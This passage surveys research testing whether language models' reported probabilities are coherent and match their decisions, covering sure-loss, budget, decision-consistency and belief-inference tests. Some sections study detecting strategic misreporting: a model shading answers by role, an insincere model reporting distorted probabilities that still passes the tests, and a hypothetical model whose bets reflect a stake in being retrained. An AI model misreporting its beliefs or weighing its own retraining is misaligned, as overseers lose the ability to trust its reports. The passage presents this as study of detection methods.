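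*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten logical checks to forecasts of real events. One check requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of "A and B". The paper scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and adjusts prices by a logarithmic rule. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score about 0.01, while reports of 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057. L is 0.05 for both pairs, but the second is arguably worse, because the model gives the opposite event a 1% chance when its other answer implies 11%.

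Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from prediction markets. It failed on 56% when the second question only reworded the first.

More coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On the market questions, violations of the conditional-probability check correlated at 0.92 with forecasting error, partly because better models do well at both. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A forecaster could pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to everything, but it would fail the conditional-probability check, because its answers for A and for B given A would multiply to 0.25, while its answer for "A and B" would be 0.5.

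### Answers from different conversations and roles

A sure-loss test assumes that all the answers come from one respondent, which is doubtful when a model gives them in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues tested how much this matters with 30 sets of related questions about future events. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets allowed a sure loss when the questions were asked in separate conversations. When they were asked in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared between conversations.

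That may be right, but the comparison isn't enough to tell. In theory, any difference between a model's answers to two wordings of a question allows a sure loss, so ordinary sampling noise could cause many of the failures across conversations. Within a conversation, a model can calculate its figure for not-A by subtracting its earlier figure for A from 100%. Asking questions together also doesn't help every system, since Jev's average miss on negations was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions about an item separately or in one request.

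A long conversation also doesn't guarantee a stable belief. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in sequence, and found that their probabilities drifted in the early rounds, although their own answers gave them no new evidence. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models had to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, but they struggled to keep the same target.

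A prompt might give a model a role, such as a weather forecaster, a cautious doctor or a character in a novel. It isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree, so Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within the batch.

Whether a model's answers should match across roles depends on what the role changes. If a prompt asks what a doctor in 1850 would have thought, the answer describes the doctor's belief and need not match the model's own estimate. Roles can also bring different information, such as a lab report that only one of them has seen. But suppose a model acts as a kidney specialist in one conversation and an insurance assessor in another. Both prompts contain the same patient file and ask for the model's best estimate of the chance of disease. The job title is not evidence about the patient's kidneys,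 so if the specialist says 60% and the assessor says 25%, no single belief explains both reports. The model may be imitating how people in those jobs talk, or shading its answer to suit what people in each job want.

Testing only within roles would hide that difference. For example, a model might report 0.8 for A and 0.2 for not-A to one audience, and 0.3 and 0.7 to another. Each pair sums to 1, so a bettor can't guarantee a profit from either pair alone. If the experimenter pools them, a bettor can buy half a ticket on A at the lower price and sell half a ticket at the higher one, for a guaranteed 25 cents per dollar staked. Andrews's advice suits someone testing whether a model can reason coherently in a given role, but someone looking for strategic misreporting also needs to compare reports across roles, with the information and the question held fixed.

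### Budget choices and Afriat's theorem

The same "if and only if" approach works for choices. In a budget test, the respondent divides a sum of money between goods several times, at different prices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function explains all the purchases if and only if they never contradict each other in the following way.

Suppose bread costs $1 and milk $2, and a shopper with $10 buys two loaves and four bottles. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys four loaves and two bottles. On each trip, the other basket would have cost only $8. The shopper therefore chose the first basket over the second when the second was cheaper, and the second over the first when the first was cheaper. If more of each good is better, no utility function can explain both choices.

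The efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It counts a choice as a preference only over baskets that cost less than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and its value is the largest e for which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. The index can equal 1 even when the choices conflict, if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this, as long as the respondent always spends the whole budget. A high score may also mean little if the test has few goods and few budgets, because the respondent then has fewer chances to be inconsistent.

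In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo sets of 25 budget choices about risky assets, payments now or later, sharing money, and food. Andrews notes that the model's average consistency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The scores fell significantly when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving models expert personas, such as an economist, made their budget choices substantially less consistent.

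### One belief and one utility function together

Afriat's theorem doesn't separate beliefs from tastes. Someone who buys many tickets that pay out if it rains may think rain is likely or may need money more on rainy days. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition for testing whether one belief and one utility function for money could together explain a set of purchases, which is a more demanding test than Afriat's.

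Suppose each ticket pays $1 in one kind of weather, and a respondent goes shopping twice.

| | Budget | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $100 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 120 | 70 |
| Second trip | $50 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 40 | 60 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test. On the first trip, the respondent bought the first basket when they could have afforded the second, which shows that they prefer the first. On the second trip, they couldn't afford the first basket, so buying the second doesn't contradict that preference.

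They fail Echenique and Saito's test, which assumes that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as the respondent gets richer. With rain tickets at 60 cents and dry tickets at 40, someone who thought rain was 60% likely would find them equally good value. Buying more rain tickets than dry ones makes sense only if the respondent thinks rain is at least 60% likely, because the extra tickets pay out when the respondent already has more money. By the same reasoning, buying more dry tickets on the second trip makes sense only if the respondent thinks rain is at most 50% likely, so no single belief can explain both purchases.

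The general condition compares pairs of payoffs in which the first is larger than the second. The pairs can come from any trips and any states, as long as each state appears equally often in first and second place, and so does each trip. For every such set of pairs, the purchases must satisfy

Π_i (price of the first payoff in pair i / price of the second payoff in pair i) ≤ 1

The balancing requirement makes the unknown probabilities cancel out, so the test needs only prices and purchases. In the example, the pairs are 120 rain tickets against 70 dry ones, and 60 dry tickets against 40 rain ones. The product is (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.5. Echenique and Saito proved that some belief and some utility function of the assumed shape explain the purchases if and only if every such product is at most 1, so none can explain these. A linear program can check all the products.

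Andrews adds a score for how badly purchases fail the test. For a given fraction e, pairs are ignored if the smaller payoff is at least e times the larger, and the score is the largest e at which the remaining pairs pass. In the example, the violation needs both pairs, and the second is ignored once e falls to 40/60, so the score is about 0.67. Purchases that fit one belief and one utility function score 1, even if the belief is made up.

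A respondent can fail the test without being confused. Both trips could make sense to someone whose need for money depends on the weather, and Echenique and Saito have a weaker version of the test that allows for this. A respondent who dislikes unknown odds may also fail, because the test assumes a single probability for each state. Andrews cites evidence that models show this dislike. He also cites newer tests that allow for it, which economists have already used on people.

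Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of this kind on model-generated data "appear not to exist", and a search of later preprints found none. The closest experiment is probably Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, but its prompts stated the returns and risks, so it could reveal only the model's tastes. A test of beliefs would offer the model tickets on events such as rain or a diagnosis, at many prices.

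## Whether a model's decisions match the probabilities it reports

If a model believes the probability of disease it reports, that probability should explain whether it recommends a test. Yamin and colleagues worked out conditions that the two answers must then meet, even when nobody knows how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary test.

### Two tests that need no utility function

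The first test checks whether the report contains everything about the patient's condition that influences the decision. If it does, then among patients with the same reported probability, those the model treats should be ill no more often than those it leaves untreated:

P(ill | report, action) = P(ill | report)

The experimenter has to know who is ill, but the model doesn't see this.

Suppose a model reports 50% for every one of 200 patients, half of whom are ill, and makes the following decisions.

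| | Treated | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Share who are ill | 73% | 22% | 50% |

The reports are well calibrated, because half of the patients are ill. But the patients the model treats are ill more than three times as often as the others, so something in their files influenced the decisions without affecting the reports. One measure of this gap is how much the decisions improve predictions of who is ill. Predictions from the reports alone have an average squared error of 0.25. Adding the decisions lowers the error by 25%, to 0.187.

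The second test checks whether the model's decisions change consistently with the probability it reports. If there are only two actions, the share of patients the model treats should never fall as the reported probability rises. This is like the switching-point check on a price list, with the reported probability in place of the row.

With three actions the rule is less simple. A model that can also defer to a human doctor may defer rarely at 5%, often at 40% and rarely again at 90%. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a a weight d_a, which is how much better the action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If q_a(p) is the share of cases with report p in which the model takes action a, then

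Σ_a q_a(p) d_a

must not fall as p rises, and must rise whenever the shares change. Suppose the weights are 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling it out. If the model diagnoses in 5%, 25% and 75% of cases as its report rises, and defers in 10%, 60% and 20%, the sum goes from 0.10 to 0.55 to 0.85, and the model passes. The experimenter doesn't know the real weights, so a linear program looks for any set that works.

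Neither test requires knowing the model's utility function. However much the model values treating an ill patient or a healthy one, those values don't change from patient to patient. If two patients have the same probability of illness, each action has the same expected utility for both, so only chance can make the model treat one and not the other.

The tests also allow for imperfect choices. Yamin and colleagues call an agent "near-rational" if its choice probabilities q maximise

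Σ_a q_a U_a(p) − C(q)

where U_a(p) is the expected utility of action a at belief p, and C is a convex function that makes some mixtures of actions costlier than others. One version of C produces an agent that usually picks the best action but makes more mistakes when the options are close, by the same formula that turns a network's scores into token probabilities. Another produces an agent that departs reluctantly from a default policy, as a chatbot might after training that kept it close to its earlier behaviour. The class also includes some agents with limited attention and some that dislike ambiguity. The first test holds even for someone who overweights losses or distorts small probabilities.

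Utility may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the file. Without this restriction, we could explain any data by supposing that the agent likes treating exactly the patients it treated.

Yamin and colleagues proved that a model passes both tests if and only if some near-rational agent who sincerely believed the reports could have produced the same data. An insincere model can therefore pass. For example, a model might believe p but always report (1 + p)/2, so that 20% becomes 60% and 40% becomes 70%, and treat everyone whose probability it believes is above 20%. It passes because its false reports keep all the information in the true ones, in the same order, and it looks like an honest agent that wants to be 60% sure before treating anyone. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests would not rule out deception by a sufficiently sophisticated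 agent.

### Results on four diagnosis tasks

The tests covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The first two tasks used real patient data, and the other two used cases drawn from probability networks built by a paediatrics specialist. Each task had 200 cases, and every question was repeated five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

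All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict statistical version of the first test. The table shows how large the failures were. The measure is the same as in the made-up example: how much the decision improves a prediction of who is ill. The last column shows the smallest rise in the weighted sum between neighbouring groups of reports, under the most favourable weights. A negative figure would mean the model failed the second test. Both columns are averages over the four tasks.

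| Model | Error removed by adding the decision | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The averages for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap also depended heavily on the task. Adding the decision removed 16.3% of the error for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. The diabetes average was 7.7%, but nearly all of that came from Llama. For the other three models, adding the decision changed the error by less than 1%.

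On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six others, including all four on diabetes, were compatible with decisions that didn't move steadily with the reported probability, and Llama narrowly failed on fever. On average, Llama still did better on this test than either version of GPT-5. Its decisions mostly moved in the right direction as its reported probabilities rose, but they also depended on a lot that those probabilities left out.

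Yamin and colleagues tried rescaling the reported probabilities so that, for example, 60% of the patients given a 60% chance of being ill were in fact ill. The models still failed the first test. Rescaling can correct a bias, but it can't add information missing from the reports.

They also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with each other. For instance, the probability of heart disease for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to be in that group. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did. The models whose decisions best matched their reports did not reliably follow it more closely. A sure-loss test on reports is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the reports with decisions.

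### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden belief from a model's answers to 16 prompts: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They collected answers on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

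Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least t. Another offered a bet that won r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. The last stated that missing a case was r times as costly as screening a healthy patient. At probability p, the bet is worth taking if

p × r ≥ (1 − p) × 1

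which means p ≥ 1/(r + 1). The same inequality decides whether screening has the lower expected cost. With t set to 1/(r + 1), all three prompts should therefore get the same answer from a model that cares only about average points or costs. Smolin and Wilder used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden belief z. The reported probability varies around z, and the chance of a "yes" to decision j is

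logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). The ratio of α_j to β_j fixes the belief at which the model says yes half the time, and β_j sets how sharply it switches. Requiring β_j to be positive builds in the second test of Yamin and colleagues.

To test whether z was useful, Smolin and Wilder inferred it from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. For the most capable models, predictions also remained accurate on a type of prompt or a domain left out when fitting the statistical model.

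Adding a second hidden number for each case barely improved predictions of the models' answers, though it should have helped if the models had reported one quantity and acted on another. But the prompts gave the models no reason to misreport, and this test would miss a fixed distortion such as (1 + p)/2, because one hidden number would still be enough to predict the answers.

For the best models, z inferred from a single probability report gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of z inferred from all the other answers. If the other answers scored 0.90, where chance is 0.5, the report alone would score at least 0.86. For weaker models, the report was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

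The matched sets also show whether models use the probability scale as instructed. Of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest and came closest to switching at the stated thresholds, however the decision was worded. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, which could be risk aversion. A weak model that reports 60% and refuses a 2:1 bet may therefore still have a usable belief, because its bets and reports can rank the patients in the same order even when its threshold for betting is wrong.

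Stated thresholds can reveal some distortions that the tests of Yamin and colleagues miss. The statistical model measures z on the scale of the reported probabilities. If a model with real belief p reported (1 + p)/2 but applied the thresholds to p, it would appear to switch at 60% when told to switch at 20%, and at 67% when told 33%. To avoid this mismatch, it would have to distort its decisions to match its reports.

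### The model's belief or the conversation's

A model's reports on a case depend so much on the reasoning before them that a belief seems to belong partly to the conversation. Smolin and Wilder followed this up by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain 20 separate times. After each stretch of reasoning, they put all 16 prompts to a copy of the conversation. They did not ask the models to settle on a number while reasoning, so that the models would not simply repeat it afterwards.

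Models' reported probabilities and decisions predicted each other even when they came from different stretches of reasoning. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both came from the same stretch. So a model seems to start every conversation with roughly the same view of a case, which its reasoning then moves in a different direction each time.

The first test of Yamin and colleagues is harder to interpret because it collects reports and decisions in separate conversations. Suppose one honest doctor reads a patient's file and gives a probability that the patient is ill, while a second, equally honest doctor reads the same file and decides on the treatment. Each will notice something the other misses, so the second doctor's decision will help to predict whether the patient is ill even after accounting for the first doctor's report, though neither has held anything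 back. Branching the report and the decision from the same reasoning avoids this problem, because both start from the same reading of the evidence and neither can influence the other.

Smolin and Wilder also applied the first test to the hidden belief inferred from all 16 answers, instead of to a single report. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and the truth was below 5% of the rate at which the condition occurred. This suggests that noise in single reports causes much of the gap. But the method partly guarantees this result, because the 16 answers include the decision being tested.

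### Betting against a stated probability

Older models did much worse when they had to bet against a market. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model should bet on an event if its own probability is higher than the market's, and against it if lower. No model bet on the correct side more than 79% of the time in any setting, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often chose the wrong side more than half the time.

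Most of the models bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss, so they could do the calculation. Each model also mostly chose the same sides whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its money or the logarithm of its money, with a correlation of roughly 85% to 90%, so the bets weren't random. One possible explanation is that the models backed whichever outcome they thought would happen and ignored the price. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely should not pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens, but they might buy it if they only want to pick the winner.

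The market's figure is also evidence, so a sensible forecaster might move their estimate towards it. That would explain a smaller bet, since moving from 60% towards 80% shrinks the disagreement with the market. It wouldn't explain a bet on the other side unless the estimate moved past the market's figure.

Pal and colleagues also measured whether models defended their answers more often when they were more confident. After each answer, they told the model it was wrong and recorded whether it changed its answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always defended more confident answers at least as often as less confident ones, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to change its answer when it was more confident. Neither a model's accuracy nor its calibration reliably predicted the size or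 direction of the gap between its beliefs and its actions.

### Declining to answer

A model's decision whether to answer a question should also depend on its beliefs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model put on its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again and allowed the models to decline.

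GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the questions' difficulty or subject. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. The switch between declining and answering was gradual, much like the shallow choice curves that some models produce on price lists.

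To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. The share of questions the model declined ranged from 66.5% when they lowered its confidence to 7.0% when they raised it. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and a quarter to a changed rule for when to decline.

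Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Adding activity from high-confidence questions may therefore make the model more likely to answer, whatever it believes about the answer. The experiment shows that the internal signal affects the decision, but it is weaker evidence that the signal is a belief about being right.

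When the instructions set a confidence threshold, the models followed it only loosely. GPT-4o declined to answer half the time even when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the opposite fault, with models that kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. Their confidence figures were useful, and they would have lost far less by following a simple rule based on them.

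The two results conflict less than they seem to, because confidence can determine which questions a model declines while the wording of the prompt determines how many. Kumaran and colleagues studied models that were willing to decline. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time, and Gemma hardly ever declined until they found a better wording among 20 paraphrases of the instructions.

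### What "knows more than it says" implies about intent

According to Yamin and colleagues, a rational agent that fails their first test must "know more than they say". In the working sense of belief, this means that the agent's decisions reflect information about the truth that its reported probabilities lack. Failing the test is a good reason not to rely on those probabilities alone, but it doesn't show that the model withheld anything on purpose.

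Rounding is enough to produce the gap. Suppose a model believes that patients in one group are 62% likely to be ill and patients in another are 68% likely. It rounds both to 65% in its reports, but treats only patients whose unrounded probability is above 65%. If its beliefs are accurate, the treated patients will be ill more often than the untreated ones, even though the model reported the same probability for both. Random variation in the reports and differences in reasoning between conversations have the same effect.

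An honest mistake can also combine with a difference in values. A doctor might underestimate how much age raises the risk of a disease and, separately, be quicker to treat older patients because they have more to lose from a missed diagnosis. The doctor's decisions would then predict who is ill better than the probabilities the doctor reports, even though the doctor believes every report. Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the belief, because no outside observer could tell the difference.

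If a report gave the true probability based on everything in the file, a decision based on the same file could add no information to the report. A gap therefore means the reports contain some error. Strategic misreporting is one possible cause. But the hypothetical model that always reports 50% overstates the risk for patients it declines to treat and understates it for those it treats, which serves no obvious goal.

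Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would decline to answer, even after they accounted for the probability it put on its answer. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither added much information beyond that activity. So each measure captured only part of the information in the model's internal activity.

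However, that signal did not amount to hidden knowledge of the right answers. Predictions of whether Gemma was correct scored 0.59 when based on its internal activity and 0.62 when based on its rescaled confidence, where guessing scores 0.5. On these questions, Gemma's internal activity contained more information about its confidence than either measure showed, but no additional information about which answers were correct.

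### Costs inferred from decisions

A model can also describe its aims inaccurately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same four diagnosis tasks to infer how models weigh a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral. If the reported probability of disease is p, the expected costs are

- diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
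- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed diagnosis
- deferring: cost of a deferral, whatever p is.

Suppose a model rules out a disease when it reports a probability below 12.5%, defers between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnoses above 50%. Set the loss from a false alarm to 1. At 50%, diagnosing and deferring have the same expected loss, so the loss from deferring is 0.5. At 12.5%, ruling out and deferring have the same expected loss, so the loss from a missed diagnosis is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. Real models don't switch at exact thresholds, and Yamin and colleagues fitted the losses that made the observed decisions most likely.

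Yamin and colleagues also asked each model directly what costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decision was the best one given its reported probability and each set of costs. For the last column, they put the model's own report into the prompt and inferred its costs again.

| Model | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs the model stated | Inferred, with its own report in the prompt |
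|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

Inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral easily explains. But the stated costs did poorly even without this comparison. Those of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a quarter of its decisions, while picking one of the three actions at random would match a third.

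All the models rated a missed diagnosis as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. A model could produce this gap by trying to seem cautious, or by repeating what medical texts say about missed diagnoses, without any aim.

Putting the models' own reports into the prompt made them more consistent but also more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. A model therefore doesn't simply combine a probability in the prompt with fixed preferences. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probabilities and predicted how much decisions would improve if the costs stayed the same, their predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvement. Allowing the costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75, but they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were trying to explain.

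When the prompt specified how to weigh the errors, the models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but GPT-5's shifted the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The inferred costs depend on the reports being close to the model's beliefs. Adding random noise that moved the reports by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%. Random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent bias in the reports would not.

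### Training a model to act on its own report

Developers can train models to make decisions that better match the probabilities they report. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) worked with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, asked the models for a probability based only on the evidence, and then asked for a decision and a new probability together. One case described a student who had passed none of nine courses. The penalty was 100 for giving unnecessary academic support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who later dropped out, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out was at least 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%.

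This design separates two faults that can't be told apart from a wrong decision alone. A model may change its probability when only the costs have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it just stated.

Before training, the models had both faults. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response, and larger models were barely better. Reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases. When the models answered without reasoning, mentioning costs also moved their stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise could explain, even though costs are no evidence about whether a student will drop out. Confusion is a more likely cause of this shift than an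 attempt to justify acting by exaggerating the risk, because the shift appeared in small models that also struggled with the basic decision rule.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the action that minimised expected cost. After training without reasoning, the excess movement in probabilities fell to between 2 and 12 percentage points. With reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the type of wording was familiar.

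The improvement in decisions carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When Yamin and colleagues excluded one type of description from training, such as bets and trades, models that answered without reasoning still made the wrong decision in 16% to 43% of cases. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on the excluded descriptions than they had before training. They had apparently learned the general rule but had also learned to recognise particular kinds of problem.

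Some prompts left out one or both costs and included an irrelevant detail instead, such as how long an intervention takes. A probability alone doesn't determine a decision, so the model was supposed to name the missing cost and decline to decide. Without training or reasoning, models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma and at least 93% for the rest. But models trained both to spot missing costs and to make decisions became worse at the decisions. When one trained model spotted missing costs and another decided the complete cases, the overall response was right 88% to 99% of the time for five of the six models.

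The training examples used the model's own probabilities and never the actual outcomes. Suppose a model reports a 60% risk for patients it treats as though their risk were 20%. This training would teach it to act on the 60%, so its decisions would match its reports even if 20% was closer to the truth.

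## Why choices alone do not fix a belief

Comparing a model's decisions with its reports is useful only if the decisions reveal something about what it believes. If a respondent to a matching-probability list switches from betting on E to taking a known chance when that chance reaches about 60%, the experimenter concludes that the respondent thinks E is about 60% likely. Even setting aside some people's dislike of unknown odds, this conclusion depends on four assumptions.

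- The respondent wants the prize.
- The respondent wants it equally whether or not E happens.
- The respondent believes that the experimenter will pay and that the stated chances are real.
- The respondent understands the task.

If one of these assumptions is false, an honest and coherent respondent may switch at the wrong row. This error is hardest to notice when the prize is worth more to the respondent in one case than in the other, because the answers can then be wrong but fully consistent with each other.

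### A stake outside the list

Suppose a respondent believes E is 60% likely, has utility equal to the square root of their money, and will receive $300 from someone else if E happens. The experimenter doesn't know about the $300 and offers a matching-probability list with a prize of $100.

If E happens, winning raises the respondent's money from $300 to $400, which adds √400 − √300 = 2.68 units of utility. If E doesn't happen, winning raises it from nothing to $100, which adds 10 units. The bet on E pays only when the respondent already has the $300, so it adds 0.60 × 2.68 = 1.61 units on average. A bet with a known chance q of winning can pay whether or not E happens, so it adds q × (0.60 × 2.68 + 0.40 × 10) = 5.61q. The two bets add the same utility on average when q = 1.61 / 5.61, or about 29%.

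The experimenter therefore records a belief of 29%, less than half the real one, although the respondent honestly chose the better option in every row.

In general, let p be the belief, d1 the utility the prize adds if E happens, and d0 the utility it adds if E doesn't happen. The respondent is indifferent when p·d1 = q × (p·d1 + (1 − p)·d0), so

q = p·d1 / (p·d1 + (1 − p)·d0)

If d1 and d0 are equal, they cancel and q = p. Otherwise, the odds the experimenter measures are the real odds multiplied by d1/d0. Here that ratio is 0.268, which turns odds of 1.5 into odds of 0.40.

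The consistency tests don't detect this. The respondent switches once on the list, at 29%, and would switch at 71% on a list of bets against E, so the two figures add up to 100%. With more than two outcomes, each matching probability is p × d for that outcome divided by the sum of p × d over all outcomes. These figures obey the rules of probability, so they pass a sure-loss test. Comparing the list with a direct report does reveal a conflict, but it makes a respondent who honestly states 60% and switches at 29% look like someone who is exaggerating.

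Kadane and Winkler, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (2012), worked out when three kinds of payment reveal a respondent's true probability for an event. Lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes all work if utility is proportional to money, because an extra $100 is then worth the same however much the respondent already has. If utility is curved but the respondent has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, and the other two come close when the payments are small. If utility is curved and the respondent does have another stake, all three can fail. Armantier and Treich, in *Eliciting Beliefs* (2013), studied scoring rules using theory and an experiment. They found complex distortions in richer settings, including ones where people had a financial stake in the event they were predicting.

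### When the event changes what a prize is worth

The outside stake can be something other than money. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a result depends on what else is true of the world. In the standard example, from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation. If he would care less about money without her, he will avoid bets that pay out if she dies, however likely he thinks her death is.

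Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert who expects a candidate to win an election but thinks this would be so disastrous that no payment would matter to her afterwards. Her d1 is zero, so q is zero whatever she believes. Someone who relied on her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance.

Questions about a model's own future could raise the same problem. Let E be "the developer will retrain this model next month", and let the prize be computing credits that the model can spend afterwards. Suppose the credits are worth 10 units to the model if its goals stay the same and 1 unit if retraining replaces them. A model that believes retraining is 60% likely switches at 0.6 / (0.6 + 4), or 13%, and an observer might suspect it of hiding what it expects. If the credits were instead worth twice as much with retraining as without it, the model would switch at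 75% and appear to think retraining more likely than it does. Nobody knows how much a model values credits in each case (d1 and d0), or whether it values them at all.

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Tsakas (2025) sets out the standard proof in *Belief identification by proxy*. Any belief that fits a person's choices can be replaced with any other belief that gives every state a nonzero probability, as long as the utility of every result in each state is multiplied by that state's old probability divided by its new one. All expected utilities, and therefore all choices, stay the same.

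For example, a respondent who believes E is 60% likely and values the prize equally in both cases would make the same choice on every bet about E as one who believes E is 20% likely and values the prize six times as much if E happens. If the prize is worth 1 unit to the first respondent either way, it is worth 3 units to the second if E happens and 0.5 units if not. Weighting the second respondent's values by probability gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as for the first.

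Savage's theorem yields exactly one set of probabilities because it describes the person as having the same utility for money in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that Savage's axioms don't imply. Probabilities inferred from choices therefore need not be the person's beliefs. Karni and Safra titled a 1996 paper on the subject *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

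As Tsakas points out, this does not matter to someone who only wants to predict more choices among the same bets, since all the descriptions predict the same choices. It matters when the belief has another use, such as advising a patient or predicting behaviour in a different setting. A price list provides only part of the evidence about a model's belief in the working sense.

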